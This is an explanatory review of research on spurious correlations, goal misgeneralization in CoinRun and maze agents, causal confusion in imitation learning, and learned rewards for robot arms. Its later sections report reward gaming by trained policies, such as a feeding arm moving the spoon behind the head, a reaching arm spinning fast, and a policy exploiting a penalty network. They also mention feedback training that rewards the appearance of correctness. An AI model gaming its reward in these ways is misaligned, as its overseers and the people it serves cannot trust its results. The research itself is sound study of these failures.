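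All this requires someone to name the spurious feature and record it for every training image, though the record can be imperfect. In the celebrity face task, the model had to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

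### The encoder had represented the bird all along

Group DRO retrains the whole network, which makes sense if the encoder has failed to learn what a waterbird looks like. To check for this failure, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
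|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background in training, and it failed on most such birds in its worst group. Yet when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds. The encoder had represented the core feature, but the head had put too much weight on the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so a strong background could outweigh the bird.

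The repair, which they call deep feature reweighting, leaves the encoder alone:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Discard the head and keep the encoder fixed.
3. Train a new linear head on a small set in which all the groups are the same size.

For the third step, they took images from the validation data, so they needed group labels only for that data. They trained ten heads on different balanced samples and averaged the heads' weights.

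The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets. CelebA is the set of celebrity faces. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never". The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group, such as Muslims or women.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
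|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New head only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining only the head works about as well as retraining the whole network. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignored the vehicles completely, because they examined the networks' scores and not their representations. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of picture below the digit. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every example in their worst mismatched group wrong. For two of the three kinds, a new head could still identify the lower picture from the representation with high accuracy. It could not do so for cars and trucks, the hardest kind, but it did nearly as well as possible on them once the digit and label disagreed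 in 1% of the training images. In these tests, an encoder missed the core feature only when the spurious feature was both perfectly correlated with the label and much easier to learn.

Results on Waterbirds may overstate how well the method works, because the networks tested on it, unlike those in the digit experiment, had already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. The encoder also matters more for some features than for others. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. A new head raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on images without their usual textures raised it to 81.4%.

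A new head can also learn to use the background again, since the background stays in the representation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Balancing the groups also doesn't help with features that sway the raters if the same raters supply the labels.

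Harder versions of both image tests were still in use in late 2025. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the make-up of the rare group between training and test, for instance by using different bird species. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one fell by about 34.7%. On the coloured digits, last-layer retraining did substantially worse. Balancing the backgrounds therefore doesn't protect a network from other changes within a group. The paper also corrects a known error in Waterbirds, which labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Because of this error, a difference of a point or two between the best methods on the original labels probably means little.

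### One head for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, with each example labeled by its environment. It tries to learn a representation on which the same head is the best possible one in every environment, without anyone having to name the spurious feature.

The coloured digits show why this might work. A head that uses only colour should predict with 80% confidence in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no single colour-only head is best in both. A head that uses only shape should predict with 75% confidence in every environment.

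Checking every possible head would be too slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut. They treat the whole network as a function $\Phi$ that outputs a score, multiply the score by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and measure whether changing $w$ would reduce the loss in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big)$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. We can calculate both terms for two predictors. One uses only colour, with the 85% confidence that fits the pooled data, and the other uses only shape.

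| Predictor | Average loss | Slope in the 80% environment | Slope in the 90% environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.42 | +0.087 | −0.087 |
| Shape only | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training learns to use colour, because colour gives a lower loss and the two slopes cancel out. IRM squares the slopes before adding them, so they can't cancel. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment set $\lambda$ to about 91,000, which makes the penalty for colour about 1,400 and the difference in loss negligible by comparison. IRM scored 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training.

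The method removes colour only because colour's relation to the label changes between environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, the slopes would have been zero and the method would have kept colour. This is a serious limitation for swaying features. Raters who like lists in answers about medicine probably like them in answers about cooking too, so that preference looks as stable as a preference for correct facts.

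### Too few environments

Even for coincidental features, two environments are rarely enough. Suppose a background has two measurable features, A and B, with equal amounts of noise. For waterbirds, A averages 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while B averages 2 and then 1. For landbirds, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for waterbirds in both environments, so a single head on A + B is optimal in both. In a third environment, where both features average −1 for waterbirds, that head labels waterbirds as landbirds and landbirds as waterbirds.

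Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove the general result for linear models in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). A mixture of spurious features must meet one condition per environment to look stable, so such a mixture exists unless there are more environments than spurious features. If there are too few environments, IRM's best solution uses such a mixture, because adding it to the core features lowers the training loss. The coloured digits have two environments and one spurious feature, but a photograph can have thousands.

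Their result for non-linear models is worse. They construct a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to the training data and all features everywhere else. With many spurious features, its penalty is so small that distinguishing it from the ideal predictor would take an exponential number of examples. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and if the correlations reverse there, it gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that the objective allows this predictor and often favors it, but doesn't show that training will find it.

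Experiments also gave reasons for doubt:

- *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the two features in the digit test, making colour the stable one and shape the spurious one, and the practical version of IRM clearly failed.
- In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one implementation had a loss of 0.69 on every classification task, in training and in testing. A predictor that always answers "50%" has the same loss, and it satisfies the penalty perfectly.
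- *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found no gain over ordinary training on its own coloured digits, although simply removing the colour worked perfectly.

### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran the largest of the early comparisons in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Averaged over the datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

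The result depends on how researchers choose settings such as $\lambda$, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing them. Their digit scores are averages over three choices of test environment, which is why ordinary training does better in their tests than in the original experiment.

| Data used to choose the settings | All datasets: ordinary / IRM | Coloured digits: ordinary / IRM |
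|---|---|---|
| Images from the training environments | 67.0% / 66.0% | 52.0% / 51.8% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8% / 62.9% | 34.2% / 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% / 69.2% | 58.5% / 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage on the digits only in the last row. Colour still predicts the label in the training environments, so choosing settings with images from those environments favours settings that let the network use colour, which defeats the purpose of IRM. Choosing them with the test environment avoids this, but assumes that data in which the correlation is broken is already available. Last-layer retraining explicitly requires such data too, and makes better use of it by training on it.

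The main reply to this comparison is that it hardly tests whether methods exclude spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven datasets, the environments change how the images look (photographs become cartoons, for example) but probably not how images relate to labels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds separate versions of the coloured digits for these two kinds of change. Where images relate to labels in the same way in every environment, IRM has no unstable correlation to remove, so one would expect it to tie with ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also say that their result doesn't refute earlier work, since the other methods might gain from the same larger networks and careful tuning that helped ordinary training.

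### Several environments for one robot

In reinforcement learning, a policy needs more than the features that stably predict the immediate reward. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but the policy also needs their speeds, which determine later rewards. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, adapt the idea to this setting. Their environments share hidden states, physics and rewards but differ in appearance, such as in background colour or camera angle.

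Zhang and colleagues' simpler method assumes that the variables are already separate and that the relations between them are linear. It uses invariant causal prediction, an older technique that searches for a set of variables whose relation to a target stays the same in every environment. The search starts with the reward as the target, then uses each variable it finds as a new target until it finds no more. For the cart, this would lead from the reward to position and angle, and from those to the speeds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the full set of causes is enough to predict all future rewards, so dropping the other variables merges the same states as bisimulation. But the search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, which rules out raw images.

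For images, they train an encoder with two outputs, one shared by all environments and one specific to each. A decoder predicts the next image from both, but the reward model receives only the shared output. An adversary keeps the shared output from revealing which environment the image came from. On a simulated running cheetah, this method, trained with two background colours, gave smaller prediction errors on new colours than pooling the data. They also tried IRM, which they found "very brittle to tune".

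The cart-and-pole test comes closest to a case where a feature predicts reward for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues gave the policy the true positions and speeds with a little noise, plus a noiseless copy multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. Because the copy had no noise, ordinary training encouraged the policy to rely on it. Over ten runs, the gap between training and test performance was far smaller with their method than with either IRM or ordinary training on the pooled data. Their method could detect the copy because the multiplier differed between the two training environments.

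## A game agent that runs right instead of fetching the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a spurious feature can stay the same across 100,000 training levels, so comparing the levels would not reveal it. The reward is also exactly what the designers intended, so a flawed reward cannot explain why an agent (a policy that acts in an environment) goes wrong.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. A program generates each level. The character starts at the far left, must get past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right.

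Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran past the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 new levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose randomly between running right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents, and its small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

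### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The game rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. In every training level, an agent that reached the right-hand end also reached the coin, so both goals earned the same reward and nothing in the data distinguished them, as with the facts and terms in the toy table. The right-hand end is a coincidental feature because moving the coin elsewhere would move the reward with it.

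Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent's capabilities generalise to the new levels, but the goal it was supposed to learn does not. They first used the term "objective robustness failure" and then adopted Rohin Shah's suggestion, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the designers choose the wrong reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to illustrate the same distinction and points out that both faults can occur together. Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent earns little reward once the coin has moved. (It differs too from what Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call reward confusion, in which a network learns the reward function itself wrongly.)

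The formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its path $\tau$ must look more like the path of something heading for a goal than like the output of a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages the probability of the path over many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ averages it over many simple rules that depend only on the square in front of the agent. Langosco and colleagues tested this calculation on a small grid. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point changed. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that they never formally define a low reward.

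### What the network represented

The CoinRun agent had two heads on one encoder, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. Apparently the critic had associated reward with the wall, while the actor had associated it with moving right. Someone who inspected only one head would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

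The encoder may still have represented the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a similar network, which had trained with the coin in its usual place, and found separate features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and walls in the third of its five convolutional layers. To check this, the researchers edited the weights to suppress the buzzsaw feature. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The coin feature also affected the critic. When the network mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, the critic's estimated chance of success briefly rose from 95% to 98%.

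Some of Langosco's team tested this network on levels where the coins had been moved, and it ran past them as well. This looks like the Waterbirds result, where the encoder represented the bird but the head put too much weight on the background, but the evidence is weaker here. When the team repeated the feature analysis on the new levels, they found no feature that picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. The encoder may recognise a coin reliably only where coins usually lie. The new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which may account for part of the change.

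In a related experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, many channels in the last convolutional layer effectively encode moves up, down, left or right. When the cheese was elsewhere, these channels often encoded moves toward the corner instead. In a network like this, the error is already present before the final head, so retraining only the head might not be enough.

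### More varied levels

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in just 2% of training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a third, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins anywhere.

Other games need more variety in their training levels. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) built three similar games and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the spurious one required different behavior. Ordinary training needed a share of about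 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third to teach the agent the true goal.

Including a small share of levels with the cheese away from the corner may not stop the mouse from learning to run to the corner, because ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose each level offers a reward of at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops when the average reward is within 0.01 of the optimum, it can end with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

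The designers also have to vary the right feature, which here is the coin's position. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, and training on more of them helped networks complete new ones. In *Understanding RL Vision*, networks trained on 100 levels completed only about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for networks trained on 100,000. But varying the platforms and enemies, however much, would not separate the coin from the right-hand end.

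### Levels chosen by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to find the rare informative levels automatically and train on them more often. They use regret, the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward that the current policy earns there. If $V(\pi,k)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $k$, the regret and the training objective are

$$G(\pi,k) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',k) - V(\pi,k), \qquad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{k}\ G(\pi,k)$$

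An adversary chooses levels where the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. This resembles group DRO, but nobody has to name the groups. The table shows why the adversary chooses levels by high regret rather than low reward.

| Level | Best possible reward | Reward for always going to the corner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
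| Cheese behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that looked for low reward could waste training on the third level, which no policy can solve. One that looked for high regret would choose the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy can observe the whole level and its worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels.

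The simpler adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. A more advanced one, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels separated the two goals, while ordinary training failed. With exact regret values, ACCEL did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals.

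Those exact values came from a program that solved each level, and such programs are rarely available outside small games. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the best reward the agent has earned there so far. If the agent has never found a good solution, the estimated regret is near zero and the adversary skips a level it should choose. This probably explains why ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels had many chests and few keys, so an agent could do well by gathering every key. In levels with many keys and few chests, it seldom earned a high reward by chance.

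The method also can't amplify levels that never occur. When no training level separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create one that did. And the reward must be correct in the rare levels, so the method can't exclude a feature that sways the raters who supply the reward.

### Two answers and a choice between them

Sometimes the only informative examples have no reward or label. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such examples to find several rules that fit the training data, then ask for just enough information to choose one. Their method, DivDis, puts two or more heads on one encoder and minimises

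$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)$$

$L(f_i)$ is the loss of head $i$ on the labelled training data. $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. An optional third term stops a head from predicting the same label for every unlabelled example.

Shah and colleagues' training images showed a digit above a vehicle, and each digit always appeared with the same kind of vehicle. Suppose that in the unlabelled images, each digit appears equally often with each kind of vehicle. A head that uses the digit and a head that uses the vehicle then agree half the time, and their mutual information is 0. It would be 0.69 if the second head either copied the first or always gave the opposite answer, so the penalty also discourages a head that uses the same feature in reverse.

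To choose between the heads, a person labels the examples on which they differ most. For the digits and vehicles, one label was enough to choose a head with over 75% accuracy, while ordinary training and group DRO did no better than guessing. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With 4 labels, it also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels. But on the usual CelebA task it reached only 55.0%. Rival methods reached at most 40.6% when the researchers tuned them without group labels, but up to 81.1% when they tuned them with group labels.

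The unlabelled data must break the correlation, but how much depends on the method. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced a related method, D-BAT, which trains each new model to disagree with the earlier ones. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT worked best when the correlation was fully reversed in the unlabelled data, and DivDis when it was absent. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. This is a problem because someone who doesn't know the spurious feature can't easily check how often it matches the label. Changing the network's architecture or pretraining could lower accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding more than two heads or models brought no meaningful improvement. Choosing between them helps only if at least one has learned the core feature.

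Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, with a method they call concept extrapolation. Their agent first learned which images came with reward in ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and the method produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of new levels, while an agent trained on the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one for the coin.

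The agent improved but still fails to collect the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm was proprietary, so outsiders could not examine how it found the two candidates. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method with the same abbreviation, for data in which the spurious correlation is complete. The person's choice between candidates matters as much as the algorithm. A person can easily see that the coin is the goal, but a rater who likes lists might well choose the candidate that rewards lists.

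### Goals left over from earlier training

None of this predicts which of two matching features an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Here, shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

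Most of these agents had trained on two goals, one after the other. After the second stage, they kept some preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that already heads for red objects can reach a red cross without learning much about crosses. This suggests that a few corrective levels at the end of training may work less well than the same levels mixed in from the start.

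Developers train language models in several stages too, but evidence about goal misgeneralization in language-model agents is thin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that a small error in the learned objective can affect many later actions in a long task. Rewarding appearances is a fault in the reward signal, unlike the failure in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. The review also discusses process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately, and it does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

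## Robot arms that learn reward from comparisons

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward, but a robot that feeds a patient usually has to learn from people, either by copying their demonstrations or by learning a reward from their comparisons. The robot can learn spurious features with either method.

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives images of only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking accurately from the light. When that network drives by itself, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, but the light stays off until it brakes. The second network has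 to predict braking from the pedestrian in the road, so it drives better despite having less information. The first network's mistake, treating an effect of braking as the reason to brake, is an example of causal confusion.

Measured results show the same pattern as the brake light thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving test by Wang and colleagues that compared networks with and without the car's recent path as an input. The network with the path predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues then produced the same effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the score.

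### Testing which inputs matter

Demonstrations alone can't show whether the light causes the braking, so de Haan and colleagues intervene:

1. They train one network to work with any subset of the inputs. At each step, the program blanks a random set of inputs and tells the network which ones are missing.
2. The network plays an episode with one subset, and the program records the total reward.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers the reward.
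4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, choosing the inputs that look helpful more often, and finally keeps the best subset.

A set of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ subsets, but the regression fits only one weight per input. On the two control tasks, the regression found the right inputs and dropped the previous action after tens of episodes.

A second version asks the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. It needed far fewer answers on the control tasks than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner gets into. This version didn't work on the Atari games.

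Both versions need inputs that each describe one thing. For the games, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of one control task, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The first version also needs the true reward of each episode, which is unavailable when the robot has to learn the reward.

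### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks to study causal confusion in learned rewards. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon, and another robot arm had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The preference labels came from each task's known true reward instead of a human rater.

They trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair of the resulting 324 recordings of behaviour gave 52,326 comparisons. They used these to train a reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

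| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Policies can also fail because reinforcement learning hasn't found the behaviour that earns the most reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the failed policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The failed policy scored higher in all three tasks (277 against 124 in feeding, for example), so the fault was in the learned reward rather than in the training.

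The labels in this experiment followed the true reward exactly, so no feature could bias the rater. The failures came entirely from incidental correlations in the recordings.

### The spoon behind the head

The true feeding reward depends partly on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The learned reward instead used the signed difference between their positions. The table shows a simplified version, in which the difference is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A lower value earns a higher score.

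| Position of the spoon | Signed difference | Score from distance | Score from signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front of the mouth | 30 cm | −30 | −30 |
| Just in front of the mouth | 5 cm | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −30 cm | −30 | +30 |

The two scores differ only in the last row. Most recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the comparisons contained little evidence against the signed difference. The policy then earned extra reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

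The network used a core feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, rather than a spurious one, but it used that feature in a way that was correct only for the recordings it had.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward network scored a folded arm lower than one that reached the target, but fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the network gave it a small positive weight. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

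### Distractors, wrong labels and missing information

Removing spurious inputs should help if they are the problem. In the reaching task, the true reward doesn't depend on the arm's joint angles or speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed all such inputs, success improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly as they added more of them back. In the feeding task, removing spurious inputs did not appear to help, because the main problem was with a core feature.

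Scratching was harder still. Its reward depends on position, movement and force together, and the learned reward failed even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and perfect labels. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input recording whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations between a few variables, much as the image classifiers learned the easiest feature.

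Tien and colleagues simulated raters who made random errors on close calls, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. These flaws made the policies much worse, although accuracy on the test pairs stayed high. When raters made errors on close calls, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but adding more data with the same share of errors seemed to do harm. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

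The reward network may also lack an input that the true reward depends on. In one version of the feeding task, apparently with a larger reward network than in the main experiment, the learned reward led to a success rate of 97.3%. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information. The reward model therefore seems to need information about the food to evaluate the feeding, even though the robot can do the task without it.

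### Why optimization exposes the error

Comparisons constrain the learned reward only for behaviour like that in the recordings. Reinforcement learning then searches a much wider range of behaviour for whatever scores highest, and tends to find behaviour whose learned reward is too high.

Suppose the learned reward for reaching is correct except that it adds 0.01 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings run from 0 to 10, the error is at most 0.1 and rarely changes which of two attempts wins, so the test doesn't detect it. But an arm that spins at a speed of 1,000 collects an extra 10, which could easily be more than it would gain by reaching the target, so a policy trained on this reward could learn to spin instead.

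In CoinRun, the researchers had to move the coin to reveal the goal misgeneralization. With the robot arms, training the policy is enough to cause the distribution shift. Held-out comparisons can't reveal the problem because they come from before the shift.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward using EPIC, a distance on which 0 means equivalent. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recordings (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced in training (0.707 against 0.598).

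They tried two natural remedies, and neither worked. First, they penalised the policy for leaving the range of the recordings, using a network trained to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit this network as well. Second, they collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they added 10 recordings of the latest policy, labelled the new pairs and updated both the reward and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. This experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that fresh data is not enough unless the comparisons are informative.

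### Choosing better questions

Chen and colleagues try to give the reward model more information with each comparison. They built six small grid-world tasks with spurious features. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Agents that go straight to the goal stop there, so still water predicts success. A comparison between a good run and a bad one usually can't show whether the reward depends on reaching the goal or on still water. A run that stops in the wrong place can, because its water settles without the agent reaching the goal.

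Their method, IMPEC, looks for such runs without anyone naming the spurious feature. It maintains a ranking of the runs that the person has already compared. It also keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights, from which it draws $M$ possible networks. Each predicts where a new run belongs in the ranking, and IMPEC picks the run with the highest information gain:

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_i(k)\,\log\frac{p_i(k)}{\bar p(k)}$$

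Here $p_i(k)$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to rank $k$, and $\bar p(k)$ is its average over the networks. If two networks assign probability 1 to the same rank, the gain is 0. If one rewards still water and ranks the run best with probability 1, while the other rewards reaching the goal and ranks it worst with probability 1, the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The person then helps place the new run in the ranking. If the ranking holds 15 runs, all of different quality, the new one has 16 possible places, and four comparisons can find the right one by halving the options each time. The program can then infer how the new run compares with all 15, so four answers yield 15 labels.

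IMPEC had a higher average reward than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks with the same number of answers, although every method did badly in one task. In a larger set of repeated runs, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for ordinary preference learning, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.08). A method that picked informative pairs without keeping a ranking also failed in 6 of 25 runs. In a further test, ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 answers.

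IMPEC doesn't require more answers from people, but they must be available during training because each question depends on the previous answers. They may also need to answer more carefully, since one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place in the ranking and create several wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noisy preferences may be a weakness. The method is also limited to recorded runs, so if no recorded agent stops away from the goal, no choice of questions will separate the goal from the still water.

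### Marking the objects that matter

A person can point to what matters instead of answering more questions. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to imitation learning, so its robot learns actions directly rather than a reward. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names objects aloud while demonstrating the task, for example by saying "pick up the cup".

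In the first stage of training, a program blacks out everything in the camera image except the marked or named objects. An encoder and a policy learn from these masked images, and part of the encoder's representation has to match the positions of the markers. In the second stage, another encoder learns to produce the same representation from the full image, so the finished robot needs no markers or spoken instructions.

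In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left and right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the centre, where the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. This comparison probably overstates CIVIL's advantage, because CIVIL also trained on scenes that recorded the block's position without a demonstration. On a real arm, Dai and colleagues deliberately put other objects in informative positions during training, such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the button the robot had to press. CIVIL outperformed both comparison methods on all four tasks.

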